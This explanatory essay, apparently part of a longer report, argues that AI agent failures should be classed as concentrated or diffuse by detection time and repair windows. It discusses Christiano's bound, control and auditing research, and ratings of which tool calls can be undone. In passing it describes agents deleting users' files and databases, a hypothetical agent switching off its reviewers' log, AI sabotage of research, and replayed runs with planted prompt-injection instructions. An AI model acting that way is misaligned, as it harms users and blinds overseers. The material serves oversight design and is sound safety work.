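# Reversibility and detection time as the line between concentrated and diffuse AI failures

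## Two ways to tell a concentrated failure from a diffuse one

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, change files or send messages. Companies increasingly let agents do this without a person approving every step, and sometimes an agent does harm. AI safety researchers sort such failures into two kinds. A concentrated, or high-stakes, failure is one whose serious damage is complete before review can stop or repair it. A diffuse, or low-stakes, failure does its damage slowly enough that review, correction and repair can limit it. This distinction affects how closely people have to watch an agent, and when.

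Many people use a quicker test, which is to count the actions that do the damage. On this counting view, a failure is concentrated if it takes one action or a few, and diffuse if it takes many. The repair view classifies a failure by whether someone can notice the damage and undo it before it grows past repair. The two views often give the same answer. If an agent pays a large sum to a fraudster in a single transfer that no bank will return, the failure is concentrated on both views. But they can give opposite answers, as in these two invented cases.

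### The shop and the clinic

An online shop asks an AI agent to delete old test data. At 2:00 p.m. the agent runs one command on the wrong database and erases every customer record and order. The website stops working immediately. By 2:04 an engineer has seen the alarm and understood it, and by 2:20 she has cut off the agent's access and started restoring a backup. The shop makes backups every fifteen minutes, stores them with a different provider, and tested a full restore the month before. It is trading again by 4:00. It has lost at most fifteen minutes of orders, and staff re-enter most of those from payment receipts.

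A clinic uses an agent to update the doses in patients' medication lists from specialists' letters. The agent misreads the unit in about forty entries a day, and each wrong entry overwrites the patient's previous entry. The clinic copies its records every night and keeps each copy for thirty days, but it shreds the letters once the agent has processed them. After 150 days a pharmacist notices the pattern. By then there are about 6,000 wrong entries, and the oldest surviving copy already contains about 4,800 of them. Some patients have also taken the wrong dose for months, and restoring the records can't undo that.

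By the count, the shop had a concentrated failure and the clinic a diffuse one. The repair view reverses both labels. "Diffuse" is an odd word for losing a database in a second, but it applies on this view because the shop had not yet suffered lasting damage when the engineer stepped in. That would have happened only if the shop had stayed shut for days or the copies had been lost too.

Detection latency is the time from a harmful action to when someone able to respond recognises it as harmful. Response time is detection latency plus the time needed to decide what to do, stop the agent and begin repair. The repair window is how long after a harmful action people can still undo its damage with acceptable effort and expense. Rollback means returning a system to a recorded earlier state.

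| | Shop | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1 | about 6,000 |
| Detection latency | 4 minutes | 150 days for the first wrong entry |
| Response time | 20 minutes | a little over 150 days |
| Repair window | a day or two, before lost trade becomes serious | 30 days, while a clean copy exists |
| Counting view | concentrated | diffuse |
| Repair view | diffuse | concentrated |

The clinic's column doesn't show that one failure can be partly inside the repair window and partly outside it. The pharmacist found the latest wrong entries within hours or days of the agent making them, and for those entries a copy with the earlier dose still exists.

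Rollback also has limits. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents in which the system saves the state of a file or database before any destructive change, so that an operator can restore it. The design doesn't guarantee that an operator can undo emails the agent has sent or requests it has made to other companies' services, because their effects lie outside the system that saved the state.

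### Real failures of both kinds

Database engineers saw both patterns long before AI agents existed. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, separates "big bang" losses, such as a million rows shrinking to ten within a minute, from "creeping" ones, such as ten rows disappearing every minute for weeks. Someone will probably notice an emptied database quickly. A gradual loss can take days to reach the right person, and engineers then have to merge older copies with everything that has changed since. When Google studied 19 of its own recovery efforts, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. This is a small sample of ordinary software bugs from one company, but it is evidence against the idea that many small losses are milder than one large one.

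Two incidents at Google resemble the shop and the clinic, though the second is an imperfect match. In February 2011 Gmail lost a significant amount of user data. Google had rehearsed a large restore many times, and it recovered more than 99% of the data from tape before its estimated deadline. In 2012 a Google Music user complained that tracks were skipping, and engineers traced the fault to a deletion process that had first run a month earlier. The process had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users. Google had 436,223 of the tracks on tape. The other 161,000 or so had been deleted before they were backed up, but most were purchased or promotional tracks whose originals the store still had. For the rest, Google asked users' own software to upload the files again. The failure could still be repaired after a month only because there were other copies of what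 the process had deleted.

Two recent reports about agents give a closer pair. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, left an agent to correct page numbers and returned from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps copies online. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer's agent deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history he could have used to rebuild them. That account rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online, so the details deserve some caution. Both agents reported the loss themselves, and both deletions were over before anyone could have stepped in, but only Baude appears to have had a copy elsewhere.

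The second incident also shows a problem with counting actions. A single clean-up job removed those 48,218 files. An engineer who reads the list of commands will count one action, while an engineer who reads the list of lost files will count 48,218. The counting view needs a rule for choosing between them, and the usual statements of that view do not include one.

### Where the definitions come from

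The published definitions do not fit either view neatly. The high-stakes side was defined first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's May 2016 essay *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we will not let it happen "even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. This looks like counting failures with the threshold set at one. But the model behind the definition also includes a delay. Reviewers can judge during training whether a course of action would be catastrophic. Once the system is acting in the world, though, there is no time to wait for their verdict.

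*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) contrasts failures that must not happen with average performance, which can be good while rare disasters still occur. It says reviewers might miss these disasters because close review is expensive. People may be able to examine tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but not the hundreds of millions produced in use.

Christiano had already defined the other side in 2021, calling a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. "Long" here means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so retraining can change the system's behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens. The definition depends partly on the number of decisions, but that number would mean little if the definition left out the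 time needed to retrain.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) first explain Christiano's distinction by number alone and leave out delay, saying that in a low-stakes setting a few misaligned actions cannot by themselves cause egregious harm. Their formal condition does include delay, because it multiplies the largest loss from any one decision by the wait before retraining. Their example is an agent that does research in an offline data centre for a fixed run, perhaps twelve hours, after which the developers reset everything. They count this as low-stakes partly because the resets limit how many coordinated actions the agent can take. One could equally say that the resets limit how long any damage inside the data centre can last, which is the repair view's reason for the same conclusion.

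The term "concentrated failure" appears in 2023, in work on auditing a fraction of what deployed AI systems do. There it means an irreversible catastrophe that an AI causes in so few actions, or in so short a time, that auditors have had no chance to review the bad ones. Many actions can therefore qualify if they happen at once. Neither the shop nor the clinic fits this definition, because the shop's loss was reversible and the clinic's took five months.

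Hebbar (2025), in *Low-stakes Control*, again draws the line by the number of actions a catastrophe takes. In a low-stakes setting it takes a great many, though he adds that this might mean only hundreds, whereas in other settings one bad action getting through is enough. He also defines low-stakes settings as ones where each action looks like an innocent mistake when inspected, so reviewers can miss the harm even if they inspect the actions in time.

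Harms can be small and numerous and still be impossible to recover from. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller harms to civilisation can accumulate until they pass a critical threshold, so an existential catastrophe need not be the single decisive event that the philosopher Toby Ord describes. The argument is about possible futures and gives no evidence on how often an office agent's mistakes accumulate in this way. But it does show that the number of harms and their permanence are separate properties, so a definition that infers one from the other will misclassify some cases.

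The repair view takes two elements from this literature, the time available for review and whether anyone can undo the result, and leaves out the number of actions. It makes part of the literature's distinction more precise, but it is not a settled consensus, and Hebbar's talk uses the same words in a different sense. The number of actions is still useful to know because it affects how likely a spot check is to find anything.

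### What hangs on the label

People can still correct a diffuse failure if they check the agent's work afterwards, but a concentrated failure has to be checked for earlier. Synchronous review must finish before an action runs, while asynchronous review happens after the action has run.

Definitions of synchronous oversight also vary. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, follow a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that defines it as watching a system in real time with the power to intervene immediately. This definition is often too loose for agents. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier incident in which an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching the screen would have had little chance of stopping it, and only a check that holds an action back until it has been reviewed is certain to come in time.

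Much of the work AI does can be checked later. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, with each tutor reviewing at least five a week. A muddled explanation of a statistics exercise usually does limited harm before a tutor reads it. Faas and colleagues expect periodic review to become more common as agents take on more work, because it scales better than watching everything live.

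*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends putting human attention before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, because a checkpoint placed after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a similar position on legal grounds. It accepts reviewing actions afterwards in some cases, but holds that agents that act irreversibly require some means for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step.

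Outsiders will often struggle to tell which label fits a deployment. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear accounts of monitoring records in 37, of where checkpoints sit in 6, and of recovery in 2. They chose the sample by hand, and companies may well have recovery arrangements that they do not publish. Even so, someone applying the repair view from public documents will usually learn how operators can see an agent's actions, but almost nothing about how they would undo them.

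The wrong label can do harm in either direction. Suppose the shop and the clinic both classify failures by count. The shop, fearing a single disastrous command, makes an employee approve everything the agent does, and the employee soon starts clicking "yes" out of habit, a danger of constant approval that Shi and DiFranzo also raise. The clinic decides that a quarterly audit is enough for such small entries, but the first audit comes two months after the last clean copy has expired.

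## How undo and review delay decide the category

The repair view depends on how much irreversible damage is done and how long an agent runs before someone corrects it. The formal version of Christiano's 2021 definition of a low-stakes situation multiplies these two quantities. He wrote it for AI systems that developers keep retraining, but a company can do the same calculation for an agent it supervises.

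### Christiano's bound

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, one after another. Christiano defines U[t](y) as the value people can expect if the system produces output y at decision t and is aligned at every later decision, meaning that it does what they would want.

ρ (rho) is a limit on how much any one decision can affect U. The latency, k, is the lag before developers can act on what the system has done. By decision t + k, they have been able to train the system on everything up to decision t.

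At worst, then, the system makes k bad decisions before retraining changes its behaviour, and each does ρ damage, for a total of ρk. Christiano's goal is for the system to finish within O(ρk√T) of the value an aligned system would have produced, where the O means "up to some constant multiple". Because of the square root, a system that runs four times as long may fall short by only twice as much, so the allowed average loss per decision halves. The goal is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, because a limit on the long-run average loss doesn't protect a company that could lose all its money in the first k decisions.

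Christiano can add up the losses from separate decisions because he defines U to value each decision from the state in which earlier ones left the world, assuming good behaviour from then on. If the first decision does $3 of irreparable damage, that $3 counts only against that decision.

Christiano's argument assumes a reviewer who can tell exactly how good each output was. The proof covers only convex learning problems, a mathematically convenient class that excludes neural network training. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but has not proved it. A deployer can still use ρk to estimate damage without relying on this argument.

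### Damage that later good behaviour cannot repair

U assumes aligned behaviour after the decision, so ρ includes only losses that later aligned behaviour cannot reverse. Suppose an order-handling agent cancels a customer's order by mistake at 10:00, and the warehouse starts packing at noon. An aligned agent would reinstate the order at 10:01 and the parcel would leave on time, so the mistake costs almost nothing. If the agent instead tells a supplier to destroy the goods, and the supplier does so, no later decision can bring them back, and ρ includes their full price.

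Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a system can recover from any error, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Some researchers score a system only against the best it could still do after its own mistakes. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A system that picks the wrong one gets a perfect score from then on, because nothing it does makes any difference. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because the wrong choice lowers U by everything the system has permanently lost, so ρ is very large and the situation is not low-stakes.

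When ρ is that large, faster retraining helps little. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano had already noted that machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a related result for agents that can ask a human mentor what to do. In general, such an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is regular enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often, but it still has to get the advice before it acts.

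Damage that increases k is easy to miss if you look only at ρ. Suppose an agent switches off the log that its reviewers read. An aligned agent would switch it back on and report the gap, so by Christiano's definition the loss is small. The real agent may do neither, and its reviewers will then take far longer to find anything. Christiano addresses this with a separate requirement that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the process that retrains them.

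### Delay measured in decisions

The quantity k is measured in decisions, not hours. It equals the rate at which agents make decisions multiplied by the delay.

A hypothetical customer-service agent can issue vouchers. It makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and the company needs 24 hours to notice a pattern of mistakes and correct the agent, so k is 24,000. If the worst lasting result of a decision is that a customer spends a $5 voucher, ρ is $5 and ρk is $120,000. With ten times as many agents running on the same model, ρk is $1.2 million, even though each agent is as careful as before and the reviewers are as quick. To get back to $120,000, the company would have to cut its delay from 24 hours to 2.4. Running one agent that waits for review after every decision would reduce k to 1, but it would also remove most of the reason for using agents.

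The $120,000 is a worst case, in which every decision goes wrong. If 2% of them do, the loss is $2,400, which is a reasonable figure for ordinary mistakes. Buhl and colleagues are concerned with an AI system sabotaging research on purpose, so they assume instead that every remaining error does as much harm as it could.

They also add a second term to Christiano's bound, ρε′T, where ε′ is the fraction of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training. This term has no square root, so it grows in proportion to the deployment's length. If one decision in a thousand sends out a wrong voucher and nobody corrects the problem, the invented company loses $5 an hour, or about $43,800 a year, for as long as the agent runs.

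For errors that developers do correct, Christiano's bound is probably too pessimistic about delay. With a fixed delay of k decisions, a developer can in theory rotate through about k separate learners, so that each gets feedback on its last decision before making its next. Each learner makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose about ρ√(kT). The method is old, and *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended it to delays that vary. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a bound that grows with delay in the same way as the best achievable bound when an adversary chooses the losses.

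The two bounds differ greatly for the voucher company, which makes 8.76 million decisions a year and would lose $43.8 million if every one were wrong. With the unknown constant set to 1, the looser bound, ρk√T, comes to about $355 million for the year, which is more than the company could lose. It would continue to exceed the maximum possible loss for about 66 years. The tighter bound comes to about $2.3 million for the year.

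Delay matters even less when mistakes come at random from a stable source. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to the total loss in this case but multiplies it in the adversarial case. Late correction therefore causes less loss when an agent is consistently clumsy than when its mistakes keep changing. But none of these long-run results reduces ρk, the amount at risk in the first 24 hours.

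### Response time against repair window

A company can rarely assign ρ a single value, because whether people can repair an action often depends on how soon they try, as it did at the clinic.

The practical test is whether people can respond within the repair window, while they can still undo the action. After that, the damage is permanent, however minor the action looked. The company should base this test on a slow response, such as the time it takes to respond to a failure that starts on a Saturday night. A later section covers how to measure this time.

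This comparison takes one action at a time, so the company also needs ρk. A spent voucher has no repair window. Losing one voucher is trivial, but losing 24,000 may not be. Where nobody can undo the damage, people have to stop the agent before the total becomes serious. A failure is diffuse only if people can respond in time to both the individual action and the accumulated total.

The cost of a late response depends on how the damage grows. The invented figures below describe three failures that have each done $1,000 of damage after two hours.

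| Time until someone stops the failure | One-step damage | Steady damage | Damage that doubles every six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 12 hours | $1,000 | $6,000 | about $3,200 |
| 24 hours | $1,000 | $12,000 | about $12,700 |
| 48 hours | $1,000 | $24,000 | about $203,000 |

One-step damage, such as a deleted folder, is complete at once. Responding late doesn't increase the damage, but the chance to repair it may have passed. Steady damage comes from an agent that repeats the same mistake at the same rate, so noticing after 48 hours instead of 2 makes the damage 24 times larger. Compounding damage grows faster as it spreads, as when other agents copy wrong figures from a shared table and pass them on. In this case, the same delay makes the loss about 200 times larger.

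Compounding damage is hard to judge early. After 12 hours it is only about half as large as the steady damage, and it takes about a day to overtake it. Before then, a reviewer who ranks the two failures by damage so far will deal with the wrong one first. Real damage can't double forever, since eventually there are no more files to corrupt or money to lose, but 48 hours is only eight doublings. A ρk estimate is also least reliable for compounding damage. It assigns a fixed amount of damage to each decision, which suits steady damage but gives too low an estimate if the damage from an early mistake keeps growing.

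### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital had a concentrated failure made up of millions of actions. The system that failed was an automated router that sent share orders to the exchanges, not an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order router received 212 small customer orders on the morning of 1 August 2012 and kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. That works out at nearly 1,500 trades a second and an average loss of about $115 a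 trade.

The damage took millions of trades, and no single one mattered much, so this looks diffuse on the counting view. It was still concentrated on the repair view, because the serious damage was complete before anyone stopped the router.

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later defended keeping to the existing rules on cancelling mistaken trades. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's technology mistakes across the market. Nearly all of these trades therefore had no repair window, and Knight had no say in whether they were cancelled.

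Knight could still sell the shares it had bought, but at a heavy loss. Popper (2012) put the cost at about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have cut the loss to roughly a tenth. This is a rough estimate, because the loss also depended on the prices Knight got afterwards.

From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails about an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits either, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

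Staff then spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. They had no procedures for an incident like this, and one attempted fix spread the fault to seven more servers. So Knight responded slowly even though people had noticed something odd from the start.

The speed of Knight's losses and the rules on cancelled trades are enough to classify the failure as concentrated, without choosing a unit to count. Counting mistakes gives the same label if the faulty software installation is treated as one mistake. But one could just as well count 212 customer orders or 4 million trades, and the developer's deleted files raise the same difficulty.

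### Why the number of actions still matters

The more bad actions an AI takes, the more likely reviewers are to catch at least one. Suppose they have a 1% chance of catching each action, independently of the others. A single bad action will almost always get through. With 100 bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500, it is over 99%.

Reviewers also have to catch the problem while the damage can still be repaired. If an agent takes one bad action a day and each can be repaired for 30 days, reviewers get about thirty chances before the first becomes permanent. On the same assumptions, they have only about a 26% chance of catching one by then. At the speed of Knight's router, 100 bad actions take less than a tenth of a second. The chances may also not be independent. If reviewers don't recognise a certain kind of mistake, a hundred copies of it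 may be no easier to catch than one, a problem discussed in a later section.

More bad actions also give developers more examples to retrain on. Once a reviewer recognises one mistake, she can search the records for others like it, and a hundred examples will usually correct a system more reliably than one. This works best when feedback is quick. If a company takes a year to find out whether its agent's decisions were good, it will get very few rounds of correction, however many small decisions the agent makes.

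Buhl and colleagues also use the count to argue that some harms are out of an agent's reach. They propose that developers estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions needed to sabotage a piece of research, and compare it with the number the agent is likely to take in a single run. In an illustrative run of 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand, the agent would take about ten bad actions, so it would be very unlikely to reach a Z of 50.

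That argument fails if errors can build up from one run to the next, which is one reason to reset the data centre between runs. It also weakens if the agent becomes able to do the same harm in fewer steps. Buhl and colleagues don't solve the problem of choosing a unit either, since they leave open what should count as one action when they retrain the system.

### When the category depends on the setup

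On the repair view, the same command can cause a diffuse failure at one company and a concentrated one at another. The shop's lost database, for example, was a diffuse failure only because the shop had a usable backup. One can fairly object that the label then describes the company's backups more than the agent. A company that wants to supervise its agents less can also cheat by calling a deployment low-stakes because of a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore.

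Christiano answered a similar worry in a discussion of his definition. The worry was that a developer might make a situation count as low-stakes by choosing a particular training setup, and so assume away the risk that an AI system tampers with its own training. He replied that low stakes is an assumption about the problem a developer faces in the world, so a developer whose own method introduces high stakes still has to deal with them. He conceded that this answer was incomplete, because U depends partly on how the developer trains the system, which leaves some room for cheating.

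His reply carries over fairly well to deployed agents. Whether the shop can restore its database in two hours is a fact about the shop, and someone can check it by trying. Buhl and colleagues similarly ask the developer first to choose a low-stakes deployment, then to give evidence that the stakes are low, ideally including regular outside checks that it is following its own procedures. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to single actions, sorting them into classes partly by the deployer's recovery arrangements, as the next section explains.

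The objection still rules out some uses of the label. A vendor can't honestly advertise an agent whose failures are always diffuse, because that depends partly on the buyer's backups and reviewers. A buyer also can't assume that the category will stay the same once the agent is running. If the shop's agent had also deleted the backups, even an engineer who responded in 20 minutes would have found nothing to restore. A company can also change the category deliberately by redesigning the deployment, which a later section covers.

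## Rating which agent actions can be undone

A company needs to know which of its agent's actions have a repair window before it can compare that window with its response time. This requires an inventory of every tool the agent can use and every form a call to that tool can take, because a tool's name is rarely enough to tell whether a call can be undone. The same database tool may look up one order or erase the whole order table, depending on the command.

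For each form, the company writes down every effect, including effects outside the system the agent is working in. Changing a delivery address alters a row in a database, but it may also redirect a parcel that is already on a van. Someone then has to work out who can restore what, from which record, and until when. The answer should be as specific as "the on-call engineer can restore the address from the change history for 90 days", because "there is an undo button" leaves out who may press it and when it stops working. The call as a whole gets the rating of its least recoverable effect.

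### What exact restoration requires

In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi set three requirements for putting things back exactly as they were:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

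An action can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. An audit log may hold the old values of every field, but the agent may still lack permission to restore them, and the log doesn't show whether a customer has already relied on a new value.

Disclosure always fails the requirement about outsiders. If an agent posts a customer's phone number on a public page and deletes it a minute later, anyone who read the page still knows the number. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Incidental notifications don't affect the rating, so if moving a meeting automatically alerts the guests, the action is still rated as a calendar change. They accept that the boundary between intended delivery and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

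### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
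| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, passwords, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

R1 requires restoration, while R2 requires only compensation, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. If an agent books the wrong flight, the airline may cancel it for a fee, which leaves the traveller roughly where she started, minus the fee. A company that rates this R2 has to say beforehand how large a fee it will accept. A refund or cancel command is not enough to justify the rating, because it doesn't limit the mistake's other consequences.

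An unrecognised call counts as R4. A company can write rules that lower the rating for particular forms of a call, but each rule should describe a specific harmless form rather than only check that dangerous words are missing. For example, a database command that starts with "SELECT" usually only reads data, but it can also run functions that change the data.

An action's reversibility class doesn't determine whether a failure is concentrated or diffuse. Deleting the shop's database would be R3, since an engineer had to restore it, but the failure was diffuse because she restored it in time.

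### Rating a customer-service agent

Suppose the shop also runs a customer-service agent, and its staff rate five of the agent's actions. The arrangements below are invented.

| Action | Who can restore what, and from which record | Until when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Nothing has changed | – | R0 |
| Edit an unsent draft | The agent, from the saved earlier version | 30 days | R1 |
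| Issue a $40 refund | The agent can cancel the refund for a $1 fee | Midnight, when the money leaves | R2, then R3 |
| Email a customer | Nobody can recall the email | – | R4 |
| Delete an account | A manager, from a hidden copy | 30 days, when the system destroys the copy | R3, then R4 |

The classes depend on how the system is set up. The draft is R1 only because the system saves earlier versions and no outsider can see the draft. Deleting an account would be R4 from the start if there were no hidden copy.

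An action's practical class is the one that will apply when people are ready to respond, so the rating has to account for any deadline on undoing it. The agent can cancel the refund for a dollar until midnight, but after that the shop has to ask the customer for the money back. If staff usually take a day to notice a wrong refund, they will usually miss the deadline, so they should treat the refund as R3.

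### How far raters agree

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers. A server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They rated 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. By these ratings, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can do something irreversible.

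Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models, and finds that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements itself, often without being able to tell whether an action was real or part of a test. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent making 1,000 calls an hour would take about eight irreversible actions in that time.

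An inventory is still needed even though tools already carry labels. Four yes-or-no labels cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. By default, a client should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. But Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, describes the labels as hints and warns that an untrusted server can mark a tool "read-only" and delete files anyway.

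Even accurate labels also leave out who can undo a change, what that would take and how long it remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own classes and found that 118 differed from their draft ratings. The labels were stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or above, using the labels instead of the draft ratings would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others. Ten of the 20 were labelled read-only but rated R4.

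The draft ratings may be wrong. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, matching the draft for 75, going higher for 67 and lower for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so it had an unusually large share of difficult cases.

Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale and poor in between. The review confirmed 28 of 34 ratings at R0 and 30 of 34 at R4, but only one of 31 at R1. It moved 15 of the other 30 R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This is worrying because the suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes without asking and without an approved budget. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery or whether an outsider had seen the change. A company that records these assumptions next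 to each rating can at least see what two raters disagree about.

### Testing the undo

An R1 rating is a testable claim, and Waghmare and Sufi tested it on small invented files and databases. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some cases another person then edited it too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on each of four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

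| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing undone, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Nothing undone, later work kept | Nothing undone, later work kept |

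They found similar problems in Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their files as commits. The documented way to undo a commit worked in the ordinary case. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record of the pending merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the same undo removed the colleague's commit from the end of the history and left the agent's in place.

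In SQLite, a widely used small database, an agent created a table, and the test then deleted the table to undo this. If someone had added a row before the deletion, that row disappeared too. The database then looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the first and last states would have reported a perfect recovery. With one type of table, the deletion also left a small internal table behind. A user who doesn't mind the leftover table could accept the deletion as compensation, but it doesn't restore the database exactly.

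SQLite made the agent's update to existing rows permanent before the tool returned, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. Writing the saved old values back restored the rows, except where someone had since changed the same row, in which case a safeguard kept the newer value.

These tests cover 16 Git and SQLite scenarios with two sets of text each, and no two people wrote at the same time. They show that an undo can fail, but not how often undos fail in practice. They also show that slow detection is harmful for another reason, which is that people add more good work on top of a mistake the longer it goes unnoticed. At the clinic, restoring a copy from before the first error would have erased five months of correct entries along with the wrong ones.

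Even the rating for closing a browser tab depends on the browser and the kind of text field. In the tested versions, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain form when the tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a richer editor.

### Replaying recorded runs

A class that looks right for one action may be wrong for a sequence. Reading a customer's file and opening a web page each change nothing on their own, but if the agent reads the file first, its request for the page could send private data to an outsider. According to Model Context Protocol, the risk of a tool that searches emails likewise depends on what other tools the agent has. Waghmare and Sufi address this with a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the company has approved every destination.

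Waghmare and Sufi tried the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public collections of test tasks. In 949 runs, the testers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these runs, and they could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of those. They also counted how often different rules would have paused the agent for approval.

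| Rule | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask by class, with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard's perfect score depends on treating web visits as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi counted them as ordinary reading, the score fell to 18, the same as asking before every change. The guard also paused ordinary runs nine more times than the simpler rule. Saving a copy before suitable file edits, so that they counted as R1, removed only one of those pauses.

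Nobody approved or refused anything in this replay. The count continues after each pause as if the agent would have done the same things regardless. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the ratings are accurate across the whole list or that using them reduces harm in real deployments. They call for independent raters and live trials.

### Two other rating schemes

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. They distinguish the agent's internal state, meaning the information and reasoning it is using, from the state of the world. Software can always restore an earlier internal state by cutting the agent's working text back to that point, but this undoes nothing in the world. If an operator restores an agent to its 2:00 state, an email it sent at 2:05 is still in the customer's inbox, and the agent may send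 it again because it has no record of the first one.

They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that people can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. It follows from these definitions that if an action that needs compensation conflicts with the user's new instructions, better planning can't avoid the loss. To reduce the loss, a company has to change the agent's tools or delay irreversible steps, since a more capable model won't help.

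Zhai and colleagues also tested how far back to go. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, going back to just before the first conflicting action discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting over. Result quality was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively.

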